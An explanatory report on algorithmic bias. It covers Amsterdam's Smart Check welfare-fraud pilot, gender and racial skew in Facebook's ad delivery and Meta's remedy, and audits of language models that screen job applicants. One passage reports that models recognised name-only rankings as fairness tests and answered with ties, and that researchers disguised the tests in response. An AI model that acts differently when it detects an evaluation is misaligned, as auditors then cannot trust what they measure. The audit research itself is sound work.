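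Another option is to hide uncertain predictions and let an official decide unaided. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) warn that this can widen disparities, because predictions tend to be less certain for groups with little data. People in those groups would then more often face slower decisions that depend on which official they get. Sargeant and colleagues prefer to show the prediction with a warning, mainly because this carries less risk under British equality law, but they do not know whether it would improve decisions.

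### The live pilot

The reweighted model had also outperformed caseworkers by 20 per cent in the city's internal tests, and the city went ahead with a pilot on real applications. City councillors heard of the project only in March 2023, just before the planned start. The pilot ran from April to July 2023 according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, or from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 applications. An enforcement officer checked whether each flagged application needed investigating, a second officer investigated those that did, and an employee of another department made the final decision.

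The bias now ran the other way:

| | More often wrongly flagged, by citizenship | More often wrongly flagged, by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, in testing | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, in testing | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The model also failed at its main task. It was supposed to flag fewer applications than caseworkers had, but it flagged more, and its flags were correct about as often as theirs. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model had replaced the caseworkers' first reading, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications. The Pulitzer Center article instead describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model. Neither account suggests that the model did better than the caseworkers.

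Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for social affairs in the city government, told the city council in late November 2023 that he was stopping the pilot. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The register lists Smart Check as out of use, but the city still presents the pre-pilot results as the model's advantages in the entry, which was last changed in September 2025. According to the entry, the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and judges applications better than staff do.

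### Why the correction did not last

The excess of flags is the easiest part to explain. Staff had judged more than half of the training cases investigation-worthy, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people. A score of 0.56 means odds of 56 to 44, or 1.27, among cases like those in the training data. If half of those cases were investigation-worthy, but only 7 in 100 real applications are, the odds for a real application with that score are

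1.27 × 7/93 = 0.096,

which is a probability of about 9 per cent. The model was therefore flagging people who were very unlikely to have made a serious error. A higher cut-off would have dealt with this, as Lighthouse Reports points out, but would not by itself explain or remove the reversal between groups.

The team had confirmed its correction on applications from 2021 and 2022, but people who applied in 2023 may have had different incomes, addresses or reasons for applying. A correction fitted to one year's gap can overshoot in the next. The first model's gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants was 4 percentage points. If a correction takes 4 points off the non-Dutch figure, but the gap among new applicants would have been only 1 point, Dutch applicants end up 3 points worse off.

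Overshooting cannot be the whole explanation, because the bias by sex also reversed in the pilot, and the weights had not targeted sex. The reweighted model was still biased against men when the city tested it. Since the pilot used the same model, the difference probably came from the applicants, from how staff judged them, or from chance. Staff may have applied a different standard in the pilot, because they were deciding about real investigations, whereas they knew their judgements in the test had no consequences.

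The pilot was small, so the difference between men and women could partly reflect chance. Suppose that half of 1,600 applicants were women, and that the model wrongly flagged 80 of the 800 men and 98 of the 800 women. Women would then be wrongly flagged about 22 per cent more often, but a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in six even if the model treated the sexes alike. If the model had wrongly flagged twice as many people of each sex, the same percentage gap would be much less likely to arise by chance. The reversal is therefore good evidence that the city had not shown its model to be fair, and weaker evidence that the model was systematically unfair to women.

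Checking combinations of attributes divides a small sample into even smaller groups. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned before the pilot that reweighting by nationality would not protect, for example, women with a migration background. Five yes-or-no attributes such as sex, citizenship and parenthood produce 32 combinations, so 1,600 applicants would give an average of 50 people in each, few enough that the city could have missed a large disparity in any one of them.

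### Do repairs work elsewhere?

Researchers have seldom tested repair methods under conditions like Amsterdam's. Of the publications that Hort and colleagues surveyed, 123 covered methods that change the data, 212 covered methods that change the training, and 56 covered methods that change the finished model or its decisions, with some covering more than one type. About 70 per cent included tests on only one kind of model. Among those with experiments, 77 per cent used the Adult census data from 1994, and 45 per cent used a single fairness measure, although researchers have used 109 in total. A method that succeeds on one old dataset by one measure may not work for next year's welfare applicants. Hort and colleagues describe data that changes over time as an unsolved problem, and add that a badly chosen fairness measure can leave people worse off than if no repair had been made.

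Four of the researchers behind the survey then tested the methods directly. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2023) compared 17 methods on eight tasks. The methods significantly improved fairness in 46 per cent of the combinations of task, model and measure, and significantly reduced the quality of predictions in 53 per cent. In 25 per cent they made both worse. No method was best in every case. A second study, *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes* (2024), found that correcting for one attribute reduced fairness for another in 57.5 per cent of cases on average. The harm to parents in Amsterdam is therefore a common side effect. The second study also found that correcting for several attributes at once reduced accuracy only slightly more than correcting for one, so the city might have avoided some of the harm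 by including parents from the start.

### Improve it, go back to caseworkers or stop?

Groot Wassink said he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias". Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to improve the model, though he accepted that the city could not say for certain that the model did not discriminate. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser at the city, later ruled out using AI to evaluate applicants again.

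Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, objects that the city went back to a process it knew was biased against women and Dutch nationals. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than officials, whose bias nobody had systematically tried to correct. They are right that cancelling the model did not make the process fair. By June 2025 the city had repeatedly postponed a promised report on bias among its own staff. Human bias can go uncorrected at other agencies too. Gore-Langton reports that the board of the benefits agency UWV had known since December 2025 that people with non-Dutch surnames received harsher fines, but the findings became public only the following October. This still doesn't justify using Smart Check, which flagged more people and was no more accurate.

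Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agrees that the existing process discriminates and says the council has always held that view. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with rising living costs and the endless paperwork that recipients face. De Zwart thinks it is wrong in principle to judge people by data on how others behaved in the past, and suggests building an algorithm to find residents who are entitled to welfare but don't claim it. Amnesty International wants governments banned from using risk-profiling algorithms and wants them to stop immediately, without waiting for the ban, as van Trigt reports in *Amnesty International* (2026).

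Others would allow such models under conditions. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that reviews government systems, accepts profiling of welfare recipients only under strict limits and without protected characteristics such as gender. Smart Check didn't use protected characteristics and was still biased. In Cursor's April 2026 article *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist who studied fairness methods for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, partly agrees with Amnesty but thinks careful engineering should make some uses possible. She points out that there are countless ways to make a model select equal numbers of men and women, and that many of them don't address the reason for wanting equality. She also thinks doing the work properly is so expensive that governments might do better to prevent fraud in the first place.

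## Job and housing adverts on Facebook: bias from optimising delivery

Unlike Amsterdam, which could test its own fraud model, an employer who advertises a vacancy on Facebook cannot test the software that picks who sees the advert, because Facebook's owner, Meta, runs it. The employer controls only the targeting, which sets who may see the advert, for example all adults in North Carolina. Meta then chooses who within that audience is shown the advert, a step called delivery, and usually aims to get as many clicks as possible for the money. An employer can therefore target men and women equally and still reach mostly men.

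The first complaints were about targeting. In 2016 ProPublica was able to place housing adverts that excluded users by "ethnic affinity". Facebook later settled several lawsuits by agreeing to stop advertisers from selecting people by age, sex or postcode for housing, job and credit adverts. Those rules did not cover how Facebook delivered the adverts. When the US housing department sued Facebook in 2019, it alleged that delivery was discriminatory too, and the company answered that the department had "no evidence". Soon afterwards, *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) provided evidence of bias in delivery.

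### How an auction can favour men without considering sex

Whenever Facebook has space to show a user an advert, Meta's software holds an auction among the adverts whose target audience includes that user. The advert with the highest total value wins:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that a user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on a link. Most advertisers set only a budget. Meta's software then bids for them, and Meta does not tell them the bid for each person.

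An advert may fail to reach women because the software predicts that they won't click, or because other advertisers bid more to reach them. Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, found the effect of competition in a field test of an advert for careers in science and technology. The advert was meant to be gender-neutral, but fewer women than men saw it. Women who saw it clicked more often than men did, so lack of interest does not explain the gap. Many advertisers want to reach young women, so they cost more to reach, and an algorithm that optimises for value for money shows the advert to more men. Women aged 25 to 34 cost the most to reach, according to a summary by the Lazaridis Institute.

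Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women are online, and both sexes click on a job advert 1 per cent of the time. The employer bids $1 per click. Leaving aside the quality score, the advert's total value is 1 cent for every viewer. The best rival offer for a man is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.25 cents. For a woman it is anywhere between 0 and 2.5 cents, because more companies are competing for her attention. The employer therefore wins 80 per cent of the auctions for men (1 ÷ 1.25) but only 40 per cent of those for women (1 ÷ 2.5). Higher bids narrow the gap:

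| Bid per click | Men reached | Women reached | Men as a share of the audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 800 | 400 | 67% |
| $2.00 | 1,000 | 800 | 56% |
| $2.50 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |

The employer's bid and the predicted click rate are the same for both sexes, so the skew comes entirely from what other companies are willing to pay to reach each sex. Deleting sex from Meta's data would not change it.

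Ali and colleagues tested this explanation by running identical adverts with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up more than 55 per cent of the people reached with the smallest budgets and less than 45 per cent with the largest. An employer with little to spend may therefore reach proportionally fewer women than one that spends more on the same advert.

### What happens when only the advert changes

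To isolate the effect of Meta's predictions, the researchers then ran adverts with different content at the same time, with the same budget and the same kind of target audience. For the sex comparisons, they uploaded lists of a million randomly generated phone numbers to Facebook, which matched each list to about 220,000 users. They repeated some tests on all adult users in the United States.

They began with adverts for bodybuilding and cosmetics. When the adverts contained only a link and a blank image, men made up 48 per cent of the bodybuilding audience and 40 per cent of the cosmetics audience. Adding headlines and text made little difference. With pictures, the bodybuilding audience was more than 75 per cent men and the cosmetics audience was more than 90 per cent women.

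The bodybuilding advert's audience was skewed towards men from the start, before users had had much chance to respond, which suggests that the software was not simply responding to men's clicks. When the researchers swapped the two pictures after about six and a half hours, the audiences reversed within an hour, although neither men nor women had significantly changed how often they clicked.

The researchers suspected that Facebook was classifying the pictures automatically. They took ten pictures, five stereotypically masculine and five stereotypically feminine, and made them 98 per cent transparent, so that people saw only a white square. Among all US users, the audience for the masculine pictures was still about 60 per cent men, compared with about 45 per cent for the feminine ones. People could not have told these adverts apart, so the software must have been using the image data.

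Job adverts also reached skewed audiences. The researchers advertised 11 occupations, each with five different photographs: a white man, a white woman, a Black man, a Black woman, and a scene without people. Adverts for lumber jobs reached an audience that was more than 90 per cent men and more than 70 per cent white. The audience for janitor adverts was more than 65 per cent women and more than 75 per cent Black. Supermarket cashier adverts reached an audience that was 85 per cent women, and taxi adverts one that was 75 per cent Black. The adverts faced the same competition, so rivals' bids alone cannot explain the different audiences.

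Facebook reports the sex that users give in their profiles, but not their race. The researchers therefore used North Carolina's public voter records, which include race. They uploaded lists of white voters from one set of regions and Black voters from another. Because Facebook reports where people saw an advert, the researchers could infer a viewer's race from the region. They could not classify about a tenth of the views, which came from outside both sets of regions.

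With this method, a regional difference can look like a racial one. If lumber jobs appeal more to people around Wilmington, where all the uploaded voters were white, the result looks like a racial skew. To address this, the researchers ran each housing advert twice, the second time with the regions reversed. The share of Black users still ranged from 51 to over 72 per cent, depending on the property. The job adverts used only one arrangement of regions, so their figures for race are less reliable than their figures for sex or the housing adverts' figures for race.

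### Is predicted interest a fair reason?

Meta's basic defence of its delivery system is that it shows people relevant adverts. Advertisers pay for responses, and users prefer adverts that interest them. This is hard to object to for many products. In the same experiments, an advert for country albums reached an audience that was 80 per cent white, and one for hip-hop albums reached an audience that was 13 per cent white. Ali and colleagues accept that one could say the system was working as intended.

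Jobs are different, mainly because a person who never sees a vacancy may not apply for it. A woman who would like to fell trees loses out because the software predicts little interest from people who resemble her. Because she isn't shown the advert, she also can't click on it and so correct the prediction. The Dutch fraud models had the same feedback problem.

But a skewed audience might reflect qualifications. An advert for truck drivers, for example, may reach mostly men because more men than women hold the licence. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) controlled for this by comparing pairs of jobs with the same requirements at companies whose workforces differ. One pair was for delivery drivers at Domino's, where most drivers are men, and at Instacart, where more are women. If qualifications explained the skew, both adverts should have reached the same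 mix of people, but on Facebook the Domino's advert's audience had a larger share of men. The study found similar results on Facebook for software engineers and sales staff, but no significant skew on LinkedIn.

The comparison rules out qualifications as the explanation but not interest, since men may prefer working for Domino's. Whether that would excuse the skew is a legal and moral question. An employer can often defend an unequal outcome by citing the job's requirements, but it is much harder to justify showing women fewer vacancies because other women clicked less.

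### The American settlement and how its remedy works

In 2022 Meta settled a housing discrimination case with the US Department of Justice and agreed to change delivery itself. Its Variance Reduction System compares the people who see a housing advert with the people who could have seen it. "Variance" here does not have its usual statistical meaning. For sex it is

½ × (|eligible share of men − actual share of men| + |eligible share of women − actual share of women|).

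The eligible share is a group's share of all the adverts that the target audience saw on Meta's platforms in the previous 30 days. If women's eligible share is 50 per cent but they account for only 35 per cent of an advert's views, women's share is 15 points too low and men's is 15 points too high, so the variance is ½ × (15 + 15) = 15 per cent. The system raises or lowers the advertiser's bid for particular viewers to bring the two shares closer together. It does not use each viewer's recorded race or sex to adjust the bid. Meta measures the overall result for race with estimates based on surnames and postcodes.

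The settlement set targets for each four-month period. For example, 91.7 per cent of housing adverts with at least 1,000 views had to have a variance of no more than 10 per cent for sex, and 81 per cent had to meet the same limit for race.

In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) found several weaknesses in these terms. The targets count views instead of people, so showing an advert once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman counts as equal. They also give a small advert the same weight as a large one. In a sample of political adverts, the largest 19 per cent received 79 per cent of all views. If housing adverts are similar, Meta could leave most views uncorrected and still meet the target for race. There is no evidence that it does so, but the outside reviewer, whom Meta pays, works only from totals that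 Meta supplies and places no test adverts.

The researchers also tested the system by running 36 pairs of adverts for products such as golf, hair care and university courses. They labelled one advert in each pair as housing, which switched the system on. In all 18 comparisons for race, the variance was above 10 per cent without the system and below 10 per cent with it, and in 15 it fell below 5 per cent. There was little skew by sex even without the system. Meta does not publish the eligible shares, so the researchers estimated them from the average result with the system on, which may make the corrected adverts look closer to the target than they are. Still, the system clearly brought adverts for very different products to a similar racial mix.

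That correction reduced the number of people the adverts reached by 9.8 per cent on average and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12 per cent. The auction example shows how this can happen. At a bid of $1, the employer reached 800 men and 400 women. Bidding $2 for women raises their number to 800, but a fixed budget may not cover the extra views. Bidding only 50 cents for men also produces equality, but it does so by cutting their number to 400, and no additional woman sees the job. Imana and colleagues call this levelling down. In four of six comparisons with the hair-care advert, Meta's system reduced the number of people reached in both groups. The researchers also tried splitting the advertiser's budget, which reached more people in every group than Meta's system did and cost less.

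Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit adverts, but it seems to have much less effect on them than on housing adverts. The audience for the same hair-care advert was 60 to 65 per cent Black with no label, 55 to 60 per cent when it was labelled as a job or credit advert, and 43 to 44 per cent when it was labelled as housing. This test covered only one product, but Meta has published no targets for jobs or credit against which anyone could check the system.

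The Justice Department announced the targets in January 2023 and said that court oversight would last until 27 June 2026. Unless the parties extended the agreement, Meta has been free since that June to relax the targets for housing too.

### European rulings on job adverts

The campaign group Global Witness advertised real vacancies on Facebook without selecting an audience by sex. According to the figures it gave British regulators, men made up 96 per cent of the people who saw an advert for mechanics and 75 per cent of those who saw one for pilots. Women made up 95 per cent of those who saw an advert for nursery nurses and 77 per cent of those who saw one for psychologists. KVIA reports that the group's tests in the Netherlands, France, India, Ireland and South Africa showed the same pattern.

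On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta's Irish subsidiary had indirectly discriminated against Dutch users by sex. Indirect discrimination is the European counterpart of disparate impact. Prakken d'Oliveira, the law firm that represented the complainants, says the tests created a presumption of discrimination, which Meta failed to refute. The institute also held that Meta must monitor how far its algorithm reinforces stereotypes and counteract them. It did not find discrimination by age, which the complainants had also alleged.

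France's rights watchdog, the Défenseur des Droits, reached a similar conclusion about sex discrimination on 10 October 2025. It gave Meta three months to fix the problem, according to *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, Anadolu Ajansı's October 2026 interview with Berty Bannor, a lawyer at one of the Dutch complainants. Both decisions came from equality bodies instead of courts, and neither is binding.

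Meta rejected the French decision, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025), and argued in the Dutch case that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it. In a statement quoted in MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, Meta says it does not let advertisers target job adverts by gender, but the complaints concern how its algorithm chooses which users see the adverts. Bannor says Meta acknowledged at the Dutch hearing that the delivery algorithm uses sex, along with age, interests and location.

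European law allows a company to justify indirect discrimination if it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Showing people adverts that interest them could well be a legitimate aim. It is harder for Meta to show that its means are necessary, because its own system for housing adverts reduces racial skew, and in the American tests that system raised the cost of reaching each person by about 12 per cent.

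## Language models that screen job applicants: why audits disagree

Many employers use software to sift job applications, and some now use a general-purpose language model for this. The model takes the job advert and a résumé and returns a score, a ranking, or a yes or no. Outsiders cannot see why it gave a particular result, but anyone with access to the model can test it with thousands of invented applicants. Researchers have done this many times since 2023. Some found a bias against Black applicants or women, others found a bias in their favour, and one large test found almost no bias.

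### Identical applications with different names

A correspondence audit compares the responses to applications that are identical except for a detail that signals the applicant's group, usually the name. Economists developed the method to test employers. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered job adverts in Boston and Chicago with made-up résumés, randomly giving each a White-sounding or African American-sounding name. Résumés with White-sounding names received 50 per cent more callbacks. NBER's *Employers' Replies to Racial Names* puts the rates at about one callback per 10 résumés with White names and one per about 15 with African American names.

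For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 large companies. Distinctively Black names lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points on average, but the gap varied widely between companies. Men and women did about equally well on average, because some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

Language models made this kind of audit inexpensive, but the first results conflicted. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), Vohra and Ravikiran sort the early audits by the direction of the bias they found. Tamkin and colleagues (2023) and Gaebler and colleagues (2024) found that models favoured women and minorities. Three audits from 2024, by An and colleagues, Lippens, and Armstrong and colleagues, found penalties for minority applicants, although all five audits had the models judge one applicant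 at a time. Nghiem and colleagues (2024) found that models favoured some groups when choosing whom to hire but penalised the same groups when setting salaries.

These audits used different models, names, jobs and questions, so comparing them cannot show which difference made their results disagree. An and colleagues, for example, had models write emails accepting or rejecting applicants. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) note in *Before a Human Reads the Name* that the models favoured White over Hispanic applicants, but that acceptance rates varied across 820 versions of the prompt.

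### Fourteen models, one question

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave the same test to 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They took about 6,000 real adverts for entry-level jobs and invented pairs of applicants who had the same education, work history, age and sex but different names. Each model acted as a hiring manager for 24,024 pairs, answering "yes" or "no" to whether each applicant should get a phone interview.

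If both applicants in a pair get the same answer, the pair adds nothing to the gap. The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, accepted only the White-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443. The gap was therefore

(953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points,

almost the same as the gap Kline and colleagues found among employers. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.92 points.

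Nine of the 13 later models favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and the other four showed no significant gap. Two of the nine results are weak enough to be chance, given how many models the researchers tested. The researchers also tested 12 of the later models for sex bias. Ten favoured women, by up to 5.8 points, and two showed no gap.

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers first overcorrected in post-training and then moved towards neutrality. OpenAI's models fit this account. GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, favoured Black names by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4-mini, from 2026, showed no gap by race or sex. But the comparison includes only one model from 2023, and Tamkin and colleagues had already reported favouritism towards minorities that year. Size may matter as well as age. The largest gap in favour of Black names came from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, while a Llama model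 almost nine times as large, released four months later, showed none. The researchers also switched off step-by-step reasoning in the GPT-5 models, and an employer might leave it on.

The averages don't show how often a name changed the answer. With the small Llama model, this happened in 3,643 pairs, or 15 per cent. About 2,180 of those changes favoured the Black name and 1,460 the White name, so most of them cancelled out, leaving a gap of 3 points. Some may be noise, because a model can answer the same request differently even at settings meant to prevent this. But an applicant who loses an interview because of a name is still harmed, even if another applicant benefits and the average gap stays small.

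### Does the way of asking decide the answer?

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the format of the question explains the conflicting results. They started from an audit by Martin Lukk (2026), in which models distributed charitable aid. The models favoured minority claimants when rating appeals one at a time, but penalised some minorities when ranking them side by side.

In the new audit, researchers sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They wrote 12 profiles for each field, each under 40 names. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, answered yes or no, or ranked four applicants, with ties allowed. The researchers planned 36 tests, one for each combination of field, answer format and comparison (Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with White applicants, and women with men). About two would look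 significant by chance at the usual 5 per cent level, so the researchers applied a stricter standard, which none of the tests met.

The order of the applications affected the rankings at least as much as the applicants' names did. In rankings of four, the applicant listed first gained 0.11 places on average. This effect was 0.094 in standardised units, compared with 0.049 for the largest effect of race or sex, but the data are too noisy to show that order matters more.

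Models can also recognise that they are being tested. When four applications differed only in name, the models almost always identified the request as a fairness test, and they ranked all four equal every time. They did the same when the four differed only in a hobby, so the ties do not show that they were hiding a racial preference. The researchers therefore disguised other rankings by mixing strong and weak applications, with each race appearing equally often at each level of quality. When the models were asked to explain the purpose of these requests in their own words, their answers mentioned a fairness test only 2 per cent of the time. When a multiple-choice question included "a test of fairness" as an option, they picked it 70 per cent of the time. Listing the option had suggested the answer, since they also picked it 74 per cent of the time for rankings that contained no racial contrast.

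In one of the researchers' own checks, a reworded instruction seemed to lower Black applicants' ratings by 0.32 points. A scheduling error had caused this by attaching Black names to weaker applications. When the researchers compared the same applications under both wordings, the effect fell to 0.01.

### What a finding of no bias rules out

Finding no difference means little if the test could not have detected one. Vohra and Ravikiran tested their usual analysis by adding artificial disparities of known size to the triage rankings. It measured a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but could not reliably tell disparities of 0.10 or 0.05 from zero. Lukk had reported a penalty of only 0.067 places, which is too small for this analysis to confirm or rule out.

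The researchers then collected many more hiring rankings, which let them rule out a penalty for Black applicants of more than 0.052 places. In the lending and triage rankings, a penalty as large as the one Lukk found could still exist. On the five-point scale for hiring, Black applicants scored 0.047 points higher, about half the advantage Lukk found, and the researchers could rule out an advantage above 0.084. For yes-or-no hiring decisions, the difference was 0.2 points against Black applicants, with a margin of error from 0.5 against them to 0.2 in their favour.

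Most of the gaps that Gao and colleagues found lie outside that last range, but the two audits do not flatly contradict each other. The range describes the average of five models, so one model could favour Black applicants by a point while the others lean slightly the other way. Qwen3.5, the only model that both audits tested, favoured Black names by 1.04 points in the first audit. The choice of applications may matter too. A name can change a yes-or-no decision only for a borderline applicant, and 12 hiring profiles may include few of these, whereas applications for 6,000 different vacancies probably include many.

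### Older applicants and post-training

Most audits vary race and sex. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) also varied age, and tested ten open models before and after post-training. The models chose which of two applicants to interview for jobs in 76 occupations, most of which require a degree. The researchers changed the name on one profile to signal race and sex, and the graduation year to suggest an age under 35 or over 45.

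Before post-training, the models chose an applicant 2.1 percentage points less often when the graduation year suggested the older age. After post-training, the gap was 5.7 points. Eight of the ten models shifted against older applicants, and all ten ended up choosing them less often than younger ones, by 1.2 to 12.7 points. Black and female applicants gained slightly, although much of that gain came from a few unusual models. The developer of one model, Olmo, has published intermediate versions. Olmo's age gap doubled from 5 to 10 points during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns from example answers, and hardly changed afterwards.

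A graduation year is a less clean signal than a name. If two applicants have the same job title and one graduated 20 years earlier, a recruiter might conclude that the older one's career has stalled. Part of the penalty could come from that inference rather than from age itself, though the older applicant loses the interview either way.

Post-training also made the models agree more with each other. The researchers counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that person less than half the time. If every model had decided by tossing a coin, about 1 per cent of applicants would have met this definition. The share was 5.6 per cent before post-training and 17.3 per cent after it. Most of the increase came from the models agreeing about qualifications, as employers would want. But the exclusion rate was 20.1 per cent for older applicants and 14.5 per cent for younger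 ones. Both groups had the same qualifications, so that difference comes from bias.

The exclusion rates depend heavily on the question. When the models rated one applicant at a time from 1 to 10, fewer than 1 per cent were excluded before post-training and roughly half afterwards. The pattern by age was similar in both versions.

### When every employer has the same bias

Scholars use the term algorithmic monoculture for a market where many employers rely on the same or similar algorithms. A bias that employers share does more harm than biases that differ. Suppose, for example, that each applicant applies to four employers. An employer that prefers younger people rejects 60 per cent of older applicants and 40 per cent of younger ones, and an employer that prefers older people does the reverse.

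| | Older applicants rejected by all four | Younger applicants rejected by all four |
|---|---|---|
| Two employers prefer each group and decide independently | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| All four prefer younger people but decide independently | 13.0% | 2.6% |
| All four use one model that prefers younger people | 60% | 40% |

If the two groups are the same size, employers reject half of all applications in every row. In the first row, the biases cancel out, as they roughly do for men and women among the employers Kline and colleagues studied. In the second row, older people are about five times as likely as younger people to be rejected by every employer (0.6⁴ compared with 0.4⁴). In the third row, applying to more employers doesn't help, because they all give the same answer.

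Real applicants have been rejected repeatedly by screening software, though this evidence does not come from language models. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed records of about 4 million applications to 156 employers that used pymetrics, a company that scored people on how they played online games. The software rejected 42 per cent of applications on average. Among people who applied for four jobs, 10 per cent were rejected for all four, compared with about 3 per cent expected if the decisions had been independent. Among people who applied for ten jobs, 4 per cent were rejected for all ten. When the researchers analysed the data from Kline and colleagues in the same way, repeated rejections were about as common as expected by chance.

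Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, object that rejection by an algorithm is not the same as unemployment. If the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm leaves no more people without a job than separate algorithms would. The first employer hires the top candidate, and the next hires the runner-up. With three candidates and two jobs, one person is left without a job whether or not the employers share a ranking. The table avoids this problem only on the assumption that employers interview everyone who passes, with no limit on the number.

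Their objection is correct about the total, but a shared bias can still change who gets the jobs. Hedden and Raghavan argue that, without knowing how the algorithms treat different groups, we have no reason to expect a shared one to exclude a particular group more often. Bone and colleagues provide some of that information, since all ten of their post-trained models were biased against older applicants. If employers relied on those models, the number of jobs would stay the same, but younger people would get more of them. One advantage of a shared algorithm is that an auditor who finds a bias has only one system to correct.

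### Do the models pick the better applicant?

An audit of names does not test whether a model can pick the better-qualified applicant. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), Castleman, Shen and colleagues wrote résumés that met a job's requirements exactly, then added or removed one to three qualifications so that one résumé in each pair was clearly better. When the difference was one qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better résumé about 90 per cent of the time, GPT-5 about 87 per cent and GPT-4o-mini about 55 per cent. In most mistakes, the model declined to choose, and few models picked the worse applicant often.

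Larger and newer models did better, so the best models of late 2026 probably make fewer mistakes than the ones tested. But accuracy fell by about 9 points when the researchers used real résumés posted online. The test also counts every qualification equally, and an extra qualification does not guarantee better work.

A model's shortlisting decision can hide a change that shows up in its score. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four open models on jobs in India. Removing three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé lowered one model's score from 72 to 59.5 out of 100, but the model still shortlisted the applicant every time. Scores were also not comparable between models. The cut-off score that best matched a model's own shortlist was 53 for one model and 73 for two others, so an employer that changed models but kept its old cut-off could get a very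 different shortlist.

Order had a strong effect here as well, but in the opposite direction from what Vohra and Ravikiran found. All four models picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second, and two picked it less than half the time when it came first. An employer has to know about this effect to correct for it by averaging results over several orders.

Roy and colleagues found no significant difference on average between surnames associated with disadvantaged castes and other surnames, but individual scores could still differ sharply. One model scored the same résumé at 85 under both the name Pooja Nadar and the name Pooja Duraisamy. After the researchers weakened the résumé by removing qualifications, the model gave Nadar 55 and Duraisamy 78. The researchers chose this example after seeing the results, so it doesn't show how often such gaps occur.

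### What explains the conflicting results

Five of the audits compare as follows:

| Audit | Models | What varied between applications | Question | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 14, from 2023 to 2026 | Name | Interview, yes or no | Oldest model favours White and male names; most later ones slightly favour Black and female names |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | 5 recent | Name | Rating, yes or no, ranking | No reliable difference |
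| Bone and colleagues | 10 open, before and after post-training | Name and graduation year | Choose one of two | Older applicants lose most |
| Keita and colleagues | 5, mostly older | Name, title, pronouns, descriptions | Salary | Higher for men |
| Castleman and colleagues | 9, mostly from 2024 and 2025 | Name, or an award that states the group | Choose one of two | White men chosen least often when models must choose |

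Audits disagree partly because they tested different models. Early audits often used GPT-3.5, which favoured men in both audits covered here that tested it. Results from that model are a poor guide to what an employer would get today.

The task a model is given seems to matter more than Gao and colleagues' results alone would suggest. Keita and colleagues asked five models to estimate a suitable salary for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions. Every model suggested higher salaries for the male versions, by 1 to 2.8 per cent on average. One of the five was a DeepSeek model, yet Gao and colleagues found that a DeepSeek model favoured women by 2.12 points when choosing whom to interview. The two audits may have used different DeepSeek models, but Nghiem and colleagues also found that the direction of bias changed between hiring and pay. A model could have learned both that it should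 not reject women and that women earn less.

The audits also used different cues. Keita and colleagues gave women's résumés words such as "empathetic" and men's words such as "decisive", because people often describe applicants this way. In a smaller experiment, they tested these words separately from the names, titles and pronouns. The masculine words raised the salary in every case. The names, titles and pronouns had a detectable effect in only four of eight cases, where they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap. An audit that changed only the name would have missed the rest of the gap. But "decisive" may also describe a useful quality, so not all of the difference is necessarily a response to sex.

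Results also depend on whether a model may call two applicants equal. Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties, and the models used them whenever the applications were identical. Castleman and colleagues also ran a version that forced a choice, in which most models picked White men least often, although GPT-5 was nearly even. Forcing a choice can reveal a slight preference that ties would hide, but it can also exaggerate how much that preference matters, since employers seldom have to choose between two identical applicants.

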